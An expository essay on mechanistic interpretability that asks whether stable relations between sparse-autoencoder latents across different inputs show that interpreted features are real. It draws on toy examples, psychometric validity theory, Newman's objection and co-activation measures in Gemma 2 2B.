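# Relational consistency across inputs as evidence that an interpreted feature is real

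## Features, sparse autoencoders and what makes a feature real

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. Much of this work involves breaking the network's internal activity into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and describing each one in words. A description can be convincing even if the network never learned or never uses the property it describes. One proposed remedy is to check whether the relations between features (firing together, lying at certain angles, causing one another) stay the same when the inputs change. Relational consistency is the degree to which they do.

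When a researcher gives the prompt "The capital city of China is" to Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, the model answers "Beijing". An analysis tool attached to one of the model's layers shows a unit that becomes active at the word "China", and an online catalog labels that unit "China". These observations leave three separate doubts about whether the network has a feature for China. The label is based on a handful of texts, so the unit might respond to Asian countries in general. The network might reach "Beijing" without using this unit. A second run of the tool might not produce such a unit at all. Evidence that settles one of these doubts can leave the others open.

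### Directions and superposition

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Early work tried to interpret the entries of this vector, called neurons, one at a time. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore began to interpret directions in the space of activation vectors instead. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) states the assumptions behind this approach. The network computes features from its input, each feature has a direction dᵢ, the network represents features by adding their directions together, and only a few features are active at once. An activation vector x is then roughly a sum Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on that token and most of the fᵢ are zero.

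This picture, the linear representation hypothesis, is a working approximation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn against assuming that a direction that works is the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal in other, unidentified structures.

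Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, in which two features share a single number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately reads both features correctly unless they occur together and cancel. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, they occur together on only one in ten thousand, so sparse features can share a dimension with few errors.

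Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can also occur without it. If two neurons represent two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypotheses hold, an algorithm can search for the directions without anyone naming the features in advance. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that someone trains on the activation vectors of the large one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as two steps:

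f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f of non-negative numbers. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, and its simplest version, ReLU, does this only to negative values. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its entry in f and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Each entry of f, with its column, is a latent, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues chose "latent" to distinguish what the SAE learned from the features the network hypothetically has.

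Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by a chosen constant λ. Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) instead of their number, and another design keeps only the K largest activations.

Suppose a network with three-dimensional activations has four features, "China", "capital city", "music" and "cooking", with directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and an SAE has learned exactly these directions as its dictionary columns. Its encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, divides by three and applies ReLU. The biases are zero and λ is 0.1.

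| Features present, each at strength 3 | x | f | x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 3) | 0.1 |
| China and capital city | (6, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 4.2 |
| All four | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

When only China is present, the encoder computes 3, −1, −1 and −1, ReLU removes the negatives, and the reconstruction is exact, even though four features share three dimensions. When two features are present, the right latents activate, but at two thirds of the right strength, because the directions overlap. When all four are present, the vector is identical to the one for an empty input, so the loss is zero even though the SAE detects none of the features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a vector with low loss without identifying the features that produced it.

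### How latents get their labels

A dictionary for a real model has thousands to a million latents, so people mostly use another language model to label them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic method in *Position*. Researchers show the labeling model some texts on which a latent is strongly active and some on which it is not, then ask what the first group has in common. The labels range from "Byzantine Empire" to "something that ends in 'it'".

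A second step scores the label. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests a network designed to be easier to interpret, GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from their top-activating contexts. It then used only each description to sort 20 new examples into those that activated the neuron and those that did not, with ten of each. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the corresponding score for SAE latents as the share of test texts on which the prediction matches the latent's actual activity. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The sparse network's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.565 for a minimal dense baseline.

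The choice of test texts matters a good deal, because a label can fit a latent's strongest activations but not its ordinary ones. The *Sparse Transformer* experiment drew its ten active examples in proportion to activation strength, which favors the cases a label is most likely to fit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) included a harder version that used only randomly chosen text fragments. Scores fell significantly, though the SAE latents still beat the baselines.

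### Ablation and steering

Labels and their scores are based on observing the network, so researchers intervene on a latent to test whether it affects the output. In an ablation, they run the prompt, encode the activation vector with the SAE, set the chosen latent to zero or to its average, decode the result, put it back into the network and run the remaining layers. They then compare the next-token probabilities with those from an unmodified run. Scores from zero ablation and mean ablation are not interchangeable, because the two methods replace the latent's value with different ones.

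In steering, the researcher instead raises a latent's activation, or adds its direction to the activation vector, and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used both ablation and steering on groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating a group for China changed the top answer to a question about China's capital from Beijing to Madrid.

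Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to distinguish these kinds of evidence. If an activation predicts that a model will refuse, refusal is decodable at that layer, but the model may not compute refusal there. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect carries over to new prompts.

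### Four things "real" can mean

Someone who calls the China feature real may be making any of four claims:

- The network learned the structure in training. The same network with random weights would lack it.
- The network uses it. Changing it changes the output, and in the direction its meaning predicts.
- The label describes it correctly, on weak activations as well as strong ones.
- It does not depend on the chosen dictionary. An SAE with another seed (the random starting point of training), another width or another sparsity setting would find it again.

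Each of these can hold while another fails.

A label can fit a feature even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) often got similar label scores from SAEs on randomly initialized networks and on trained ones.

A network can use a feature that has the wrong label. Deng and colleagues extracted latents from prompts about Spain and found that none of the latents' catalog descriptions mentioned Spain, so a search of the catalog for "Spain" would have missed them. Some latents for the word "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland. Yet swapping one country's latents for another's produced the expected answer in 96 percent of cases on average.

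How a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides up what a network has learned can depend on the SAE itself. Gemma 2 2B has learned which letter words begin with, information that an untrained network could not have. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Chanin and colleagues on one SAE for this model, where a latent for words beginning with S generally works well but stays at zero on the word "short". A latent specific to that word carries the information instead. Ablating this latent on "short" lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 points on the model's raw output scale, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. This effect, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, is called absorption. Its measured rate rises with the dictionary's width and sparsity. The network has therefore learned the first-letter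 information, but the split between an "S" latent that misses "short" and a separate latent for that word comes at least partly from the SAE.

Finally, a direction can be independent of any dictionary and still have no functional effect. Braun and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, examined the direction along which one layer's activations vary most, which can be found without an SAE. Past the first token of the text, replacing the values along this direction with values from other inputs had no functional effect. Yet an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to it, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's outputs used two. Another study in the survey found that a component with little variance can matter a great deal. The component held about 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector but accounted for most of the vector's effect. Exchanging it for the matching component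 of a second concept brought the second concept into the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for exchanging everything else. An SAE's training loss rewards capturing variance, which is a poor indicator of what the network uses.

### Where artifacts come from

An artifact is an apparent feature, or an apparent relation between features, that comes from something other than what the network learned. Artifacts have four main sources, and a check that catches those from one source may miss those from the others.

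The label a neuron gets can depend on the data sample. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In a set of Quora questions, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they opened with a date, and in a collection of novels they described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who saw only one of these corpora could label the neuron with confidence. Across four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the kind of sentence that lies furthest in a given direction varies from corpus to corpus.

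The decomposition method can itself produce a feature that the network lacks. In the earlier example of four features in three dimensions, suppose we add one latent to the dictionary with the direction (2, 0, 0), the sum of "China" and "capital city". After suitable changes to the encoder, the new latent alone rebuilds the vector (6, 0, 0) exactly, and the loss on that input falls from 4.2 to 0.1. The "China" latent now stays at zero on a text about the capital of China. By construction, this network has no separate feature for China's capital, but the SAE achieves a lower loss on this input by inventing one. Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in data made of two clusters of points, where a dictionary of 1,000 latents reached a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties.

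*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives such oddities of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from their training objective. It shows that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is active. But a network could easily have a feature that occurs only with another, such as "Beijing" with "China", and the latents of an optimal SAE would not preserve that relation. Real SAEs satisfy Dorrell's conditions on their training data and fail them increasingly on more distant data, so the distortion also changes with the inputs.

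*High-dimensional space.* Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their labeling exercise with random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 percent of the neurons and 82 percent of the random directions, compared with 14 percent of randomly drawn sets of sentences. Sentences with similar meanings sit close together in BERT's space, so the top sentences for almost any direction include a cluster of similar ones. Geometry can also force relations between directions. Four directions in three dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so the cosine of −1/3 between every pair in the example above reflects the lack of room rather than anything about music or cooking. The SAEs that Deng and colleagues used have 16,384 latents per layer, or about 134 million pairs, so a relation with a one-in-a-million probability of arising by chance would still appear in about 134 of them.

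The analyst chooses the threshold, the prompts, the type of ablation and the examples to show. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how much such choices matter for circuits, the sets of units and connections that researchers think produce a behavior. Across about 7,600 defensible variants of the analysis, all of the same model on the same task, two variants picked at random led to different conclusions 73 percent of the time. The most common conclusion, reached by 41 percent of variants, was that the behavior lies in a broad set of units in the early layers. The second most common, reached by 28 percent, was that it lies in a small set in the late layers.

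## The argument from stable relations to real features

A researcher who had only Quora questions would have concluded that BERT's neuron 221 responds to text about the meaning of songs. Results on other corpora showed that this was wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this kind of mistake the interpretability illusion, and they attribute it partly to common text corpora each covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They therefore distinguish global concepts, which a direction tracks in every corpus, from dataset-level concepts, which it tracks in one, and local concepts, which hold only in a small region of activation space.

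The illusion may not affect some neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined neurons that predict one specific next token, and the prompts that most activated them came from at least two subsets of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Two subsets are a weak test, though, because a neuron could behave the same way on two kinds of prose and differently on computer code.

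Running neuron 221 on four corpora tests whether a single label holds across all of them. A relational test also checks whether the neuron's relations to other units hold. If the neuron really represents songs, it should activate together with other music units, in Wikipedia as well as on Quora.

### Measuring whether a relation holds

Let R(i, j; D) be some measured relation between latents i and j on a set of inputs D. The researcher measures it on two sets and takes the difference:

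Δ(i, j) = |R(i, j; D₁) − R(i, j; D₂)|

Suppose D₁ is 10,000 news passages. A "China" latent is active in 200 of them, a "capital city" latent in 300, and both in 60. If the two were independent, both would be active in about 6 passages, so they co-activate ten times as often as expected by chance. In D₂, 10,000 encyclopedia passages, the counts are 100, 500 and 45, and the expected joint count is 5, so the ratio is nine. With R as the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, R is 3.32 in D₁ and 3.17 in D₂, and Δ is 0.15. The joint count fell by a quarter, but most of that drop comes from the latents' different frequencies in the two corpora.

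A small Δ means little without a null control. Most pairs of latents are probably unrelated in any corpus, so their R stays near zero and their Δ is small too. One suitable control compares the pair's value on D₁ with the values of randomly chosen other pairs on D₂:

Δ₀ = |R(i, j; D₁) − R(k, l; D₂)|

If the random pairs have R near zero, Δ₀ is about 3.3 for China and capital city, far above 0.15. For an unrelated pair, Δ and Δ₀ are both near zero, so the pair's stability does not count as evidence. This control shows that the relation is specific to the pair. Another control, such as the same measurement on an untrained network, is needed to show that the network learned the relation.

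Some relations between features cannot vary with the inputs. Training fixes the feature directions in an SAE's dictionary, so the cosine between two of them is the same on every corpus, and comparing it across corpora tests nothing. The comparison is a test only if the researcher estimates the directions separately from each set of inputs.

### Weak and strong changes of input

Agreement between two measurements is better evidence the less the measurements have in common. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a paper on psychological testing, place reliability and validity at opposite ends of a scale. Reliability is the agreement between two maximally similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity is the agreement between two maximally different ways of measuring it. Comparing two halves of one test falls close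 to the reliability end.

Changes of input for a neural network can be ranked in the same spirit, from weakest to strongest:

| Change from D₁ to D₂ | What a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Random halves of one corpus | A fluke of a small sample |
| Paraphrases of the same texts | Dependence on particular words |
| New topics | Dependence on one subject |
| New domains, such as novels after Quora | Dependence on one corpus's style and contents |
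| Edited counterfactual inputs | A second property that accompanies the concept in natural text |

Neuron 221 would almost certainly pass at the first grade, since both halves of the Quora set would show questions about songs, but it fails at the fourth. The order of the grades is only approximate, because a free paraphrase can change a text more than switching to a neighboring topic.

Edited inputs rank highest because they separate properties that occur together in natural text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show which one a latent represents. Suppose all the positive texts in a corpus are film reviews and all the negative ones are complaints about airlines. Adding more of either won't help, but rewriting a film review to be hostile will. However, researchers can only edit properties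 they have thought of, and an edited text may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Other kinds of consistency

Relational consistency is easy to confuse with four other things. One is the consistency of a single unit's label, which the BERT study tested. A latent can keep its label on every corpus while its links to other latents change, and the link between two latents can stay the same even when both are badly labeled.

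Testing reproducibility across seeds means changing the dictionary while keeping the inputs fixed. Reproducibility across seeds and relational consistency across inputs can differ, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, since individual latents may vary between independently trained SAEs even though the subspaces they occupy recur. Similarity between networks is a third property, which compares two models and could be high even if the relations inside each one depended heavily on the corpus.

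Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly a network responds to different inputs. A researcher shows the network a hundred images, say, and records how similar its activation vectors are for each pair. Let X be the table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. XXᵀ gives the similarities between inputs, and XᵀX gives the relations between units. Rotating the activation space by a matrix Q replaces X with XQ. The first product becomes XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so the similarities between inputs do not change. The second becomes QᵀXᵀXQ, which is generally a different table. Two networks can therefore have identical similarities between images while the relations between their units differ.

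### The argument and its premises

The inference from stable relations to real features runs as follows:

1. Real features stand in stable relations to one another.
2. Artifacts rarely do.
3. The relations among these latents are stable.
4. So these latents probably correspond to real features.

The success of neural networks supports the first premise. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) borrows the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science to argue that networks' accurate predictions on unseen data would be miraculous if their representations didn't at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the world. China's connection to Beijing doesn't depend on the corpus, so a network that represents both should preserve the connection. But this argument supports the network's representations as a whole and gives no particular reason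 to trust an individual latent that an SAE has extracted from them.

Some real features also have relations that should change across inputs. A feature for Beijing might be active alongside one for athletics in news from the summer of 2008 but not in a geography textbook. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that whether the stability of test scores counts for or against an interpretation depends on the theory of what is being measured. The SAE can also make a relation unstable. The latent for words beginning with S that stays at zero on "short" would have unstable relations on texts full of such exceptions, even though the network encodes the first letters of those words. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a feature unless a theory predicted that the relation would hold.

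The second premise is the most doubtful. An artifact of the SAE will appear wherever the researcher applies the SAE. In the earlier toy network, the SAE's invented latent for China's capital activates in place of the "China" latent whenever both features are present, so the two latents are never active together. This mutual exclusion would hold in news, novels and edited sentences, yet nothing in the network corresponds to it. Similarly, if a confounding third property drives two latents in both corpora, the latents will stay correlated even without a direct connection.

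The third premise has to be tested by measurement, and the main danger is selection bias. A researcher who picks the strongest relations out of 134 million pairs on D₁ will include some that are strong only by chance, and so needs to check them on a D₂ that wasn't used to choose them.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how the strength of the argument depends on the second premise:

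P(real | pass) / P(artifact | pass) = P(real) / P(artifact) × P(pass | real) / P(pass | artifact)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a latent is as likely to be real as not before the test, and real features pass 90 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show what matters:

| Share of artifacts that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of "real" after a pass | Probability of "real" after a failure |
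|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

When most artifacts pass the test, a pass raises the probability that a latent is real only from 0.5 to 0.6. Even if every real feature passed, the probability would rise only to about 0.63. Lowering the artifact pass rate to 0.05 raises it to 0.95. The starting probability also matters. If only one latent in ten is real, a pass gives a probability of 0.67 on the strict test, which few artifacts pass, and 0.14 on the lax test, which most artifacts pass.

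Each null control estimates the artifact pass rate for only one kind of artifact. An untrained network can be used to estimate how often the test passes structure that didn't come from training, but not how often it passes learned directions that the network doesn't use. The artifact pass rate might therefore be 0.05 when "real" means learned and 0.6 when it means used. Passing the test would then be strong evidence that the network learned the feature but weak evidence that it uses it.

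Repeating the test can create false confidence. Five independent passes on the lax test would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and bring the probability to 0.88. But an artifact of the SAE that passes once will tend to pass again. If each latent, real or not, either passes all five tests or fails all five, then five passes provide no more evidence than one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) captures this dependence with a measure called co-explanation, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the joint probability a hypothesis gives to several observations and the product of the probabilities it gives to each alone. In this example, the artifact hypothesis gives five passes a joint probability of 0.6, but the product of the separate probabilities is only about 0.08, so multiplying the separate rates makes the artifact hypothesis look much less likely than it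 is.

### The precedent in psychological testing

Psychologists in the 1950s had a similar problem in deciding whether a questionnaire measured something like anxiety, which nobody can observe directly and no single behavior perfectly indicates. Cronbach and Meehl answered that a scientist makes clear what a thing is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking system of such laws a nomological network and required that at least some of the laws involve observable quantities.

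Their example is a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair intellectual performance, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. All of these fit the anxiety reading. X's negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and values count against the ambition reading, because an ambition test should correlate with them.

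This is more demanding than checking for stability, because a theory predicts which relations should appear and which should not. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high correlations among a test's items support its validity only if the theory predicts them, and that high internal consistency can even lower validity. For the "China" latent, the theory might predict co-activation with "Beijing" on every corpus and little with "Madrid", except in texts that discuss both places. A stable relation that no one predicted is weaker evidence, since the SAE or the data could easily have produced it.

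Campbell and Fiske turned the two halves of this idea into a procedure. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity means that it differs from measures of other traits. To test both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. They set four conditions:

- Two different methods agree substantially on the same trait.
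- This agreement is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
- It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- The pattern of relations among the traits is the same whichever methods the researcher uses.

The fourth condition closely resembles relational consistency, with the method changing in place of the inputs. Campbell and Fiske didn't treat it as sufficient.

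Real data often failed to meet the other conditions. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they reanalyzed, peer ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Yet peer ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16, so the ratings mostly reflected something about how peers rate. In a study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, which was about as high as the wheel's retest correlations for each drive. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in a different apparatus correlated at 0.48. A researcher who had only the wheel could have repeatedly found the same strong link between hunger and thirst, and much of it would have come from the wheel. An SAE is also a measuring apparatus, and testing it on new inputs doesn't remove its contribution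 to the relations found between features.

*Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, applies both ideas to interpretability. Its table of methods lists two SAE seeds, probing (training a simple classifier to read a concept from the activations) and analysis of the network's weights. It fills in only the comparison between seeds, where agreement is low to moderate for most latents. Its nomological network includes the prediction that a latent is active on texts matching its label, but it counts the usual evidence for this as circular, because the label came from those texts. It reports that researchers rarely run the discriminant test, which for a "deception" latent would mean checking that it is inactive on sarcasm and fiction.

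Psychology offers more of a method here than a record of success. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to test such networks quantitatively, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### Newman's objection

Even a rich pattern of relations may not show what the related things are. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) raised a version of this problem against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the external world. Newman explains that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. A group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as dots on paper with lines joining the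 right pairs. But one can give any collection with the right number of members any structure by defining a suitable relation on it. So if the relation is unspecified, the claim that the world has a certain structure tells us almost nothing except how many things the world contains.

Newman argues that it does not help to count only real relations and exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. Suppose four objects are named a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links a to each of the others, and it is more than an arbitrary list. Requiring an "important" relation does not help either, because we cannot rank relations by importance if we know only which objects they connect. He concludes that Russell needs at least one relation that we know directly, such as being causally close.

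Interpretability researchers usually define a relation, such as co-activation or cosine similarity, before they measure it. A finding that two latents co-activate ten times more often than chance therefore gives far more information than the number of latents. The evidence is weaker if researchers try many measures and thresholds and report whichever one gives matching patterns on D₁ and D₂, because almost any set of latents will match given enough freedom to choose the relation.

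A second problem is that fixing the relation may not tell us which object is which. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes a reading of Russell on which we know only the number of objects from one on which we also know the real structure of their relations, but not which object is which. TheIatter is substantial knowledge, and interpretability can easily leave us with only that. In the toy network, the cosine between every pair of directions is −1/3, so all 24 ways of assigning the labels "China", "capital city", "music" and "cooking" fit the geometry equally well. If the only relation were a link between China and capital city, four assignments would still fit.

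Philosophers have offered several replies to Newman's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reviews. One reply keeps some relations that apply to both observable and unobservable things, which ties the structure to what we can observe. William Demopoulos objects that the resulting theory still has no content beyond its observable consequences and the number of objects. Another reply admits only natural or causal relations. Demopoulos answers that theories also include significant claims about relations that are not natural. Co-activation may well be such a relation. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, returns to the no-miracles argument as the simplest answer. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) denies that the charge of triviality shows structural knowledge to be uninformative.

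The anchoring reply works better for neural networks than for physics. Researchers can read every activation, so nothing inside the network is unobservable in Russell's sense. They can also see which texts activate a latent and which tokens it makes more likely. These connections to inputs and outputs distinguish latents that would be interchangeable if we considered only their relations to one another.

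Psychologists have had a similar dispute. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that when a term is defined by its place in a system of laws, it can usually be interpreted in several ways, and that gaps in the system make its meaning vaguer. Denny Borsboom later objected that such a system, called a nomological network, gives a term a meaning without showing that it refers to anything. For Borsboom, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the network approach for broad abilities such as reasoning, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess them as internal attributes, but allows that interpretability gives the causal account some support for narrower concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can test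 the causal role of these narrower features directly. If two latents have the same pattern of relations, but one represents "China" and the other "Spain", raising the first should make the model more likely to answer "Beijing", and raising the second should make "Madrid" more likely.

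## Features that fire together

Co-activation is the easiest relation between latents to measure, because it requires only a record of which latents are active on which inputs. The ratio used earlier for "China" and "capital city" compares the number of inputs on which both latents are active with the number expected by chance. Researchers more often use coefficients with a fixed range, which make thousands of pairs easier to rank.

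### Phi and Jaccard similarity

Take two latents, A and B, and N passages of text. Let m₁₁ be the number of passages on which both are active, m₁₀ the number on which only A is, m₀₁ the number on which only B is, and m₀₀ the number on which neither is. A is active on n_A passages in total and B on n_B. Then

Jaccard = m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁)

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n_A(N − n_A) · n_B(N − n_B))

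Jaccard similarity is the number of passages on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones that record whether each latent is active on each passage. It is 1 if the latents are always active together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they are active together less often than they would be by chance.

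Suppose features A and B are each active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and both are active on 60. Each is then active without the other on 40, and neither is active on 9,860. Jaccard similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Phi is (60 × 9,860 − 40 × 40) / (100 × 9,900), or about 0.60.

The two measures differ in how they treat the 9,860 passages on which neither latent fires. Jaccard similarity leaves them out, while phi uses them to calculate the overlap expected by chance. A third measure, the simple matching coefficient, counts them as agreement. Its value is 0.992 for this pair, but it would be about 0.98 for two independent latents that fire as often as these, so it is nearly useless for latents that are rarely active.

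Phi can also understate how closely two latents are related. If a "Beijing" latent is active on 100 passages and a "China" latent is active on those and 900 others, phi is only 0.30, even though the first is never active without the second. If two latents are each active on 100 passages but never on the same one, phi is −0.01, which is hard to distinguish from independence.

### How a shared topic produces a stable correlation

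Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 passages are legal. Latent A responds to the names of courts and latent B to Latin phrases. Each is active on 100 of the legal passages, or a fifth of them, and on no others. The two are independent within the legal passages, so both are active on a twenty-fifth of them, or 20.

| Passages counted | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
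| All 10,000 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 9,820 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| The 500 legal ones | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 0 | 0.11 |

Over the whole corpus, the latents are active together twenty times as often as chance predicts. Within the legal passages, they are active together only as often as chance predicts. Jaccard similarity is the same in both cases, because the two rows differ only in the passages where neither latent is active, which it ignores. Anyone who uses it therefore has to compare it with its chance value within the topic, which here is also 0.11.

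The pooled correlation is very stable. Any random half of the corpus will give about 0.19 again. It even survives a change of corpus. If legal texts make up a share s of the passages and each latent is active on a share q of the legal ones, then

φ = q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

With q at 0.2, phi is 0.20 when one passage in 200 is legal, 0.18 when one in ten is, and 0.16 when a quarter are. It reaches zero only in a corpus of nothing but legal texts. The correlation would therefore pass a consistency test that moved from news to novels to encyclopedias, a fairly strong change of inputs, even though the common cause would still be in place.

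This can happen even if both latents are real features, one for court names and the other for Latin phrases. But the correlation does little to support those labels. If B actually responded to numbered footnotes in legal texts, at the same rate and just as independently of A, phi would be the same.

### Co-activation and direction in Gemma 2 2B

Li and colleagues looked for co-activation structure across a whole dictionary. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active, meaning they had an activation above 1. Two latents counted as co-active if both were active in the same block of 256 tokens. From these counts they calculated a similarity score for each pair, then used spectral clustering to divide the latents into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

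Dividing the features into two groups gave one active mainly on code and mathematics and another active mainly on English text. With three groups, the English group mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

The clustering made no use of the latents' directions, so Li and colleagues could then check whether latents that are active together also point in similar directions. They did this in two ways:

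- They clustered the latents a second time, by the cosine between their directions, and measured how much one grouping reveals about the other (the adjusted mutual information).
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's co-activation group from its direction, using 80 percent of the latents for training and the rest for testing.

As a null control for the comparison of groupings, they shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters, and the real result was 954 standard deviations away from this control. For the classifier, they replaced the latents' directions with random ones, and the real result was 74 standard deviations away. Phi gave the closest match of the five co-activation measures they tried.

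Shuffling the labels preserves only the group sizes, so it rules out a match that comes from group sizes alone. The random directions rule out the possibility that a classifier with so many dimensions could predict any grouping. Together, these controls make chance an untenable explanation, and Li and colleagues call the groups real in this sense.

Standard deviations measure how confidently we can rule out chance, not how strong the link is. A fifth of the dictionary is about 3,300 latents. With two equal groups, a classifier that got only 60 percent of those latents right would be about 11 standard deviations above guessing.

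The controls also don't rule out several explanations other than chance. One is a common cause, as in the legal example. Two latents can count as co-active even when they are 200 tokens apart, so the measure mostly records which latents occur in the same kind of document, and the groups do correspond to kinds of document. The finding is then that latents for code and mathematics tend to point in similar directions. This describes the broad layout of the dictionary but provides little evidence about whether any particular pair of latents belongs together.

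### Can SAE training create the link?

Another explanation is that the SAE itself ties direction to co-activation. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show how this can happen using artificial data built from five features with perpendicular directions. Each feature was active 40 percent of the time, so two were active on average. One feature, f₀, was correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with one another. They then trained SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of latents active per input.

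With L0 at the correct value of 2, the SAE recovered all five directions. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of f₀. This component had the same sign as the feature's correlation with f₀ and grew with the strength of that correlation. The four features were uncorrelated with one another, and their latents did not mix. Starting the SAE at the correct solution did not help, because training moved it away.

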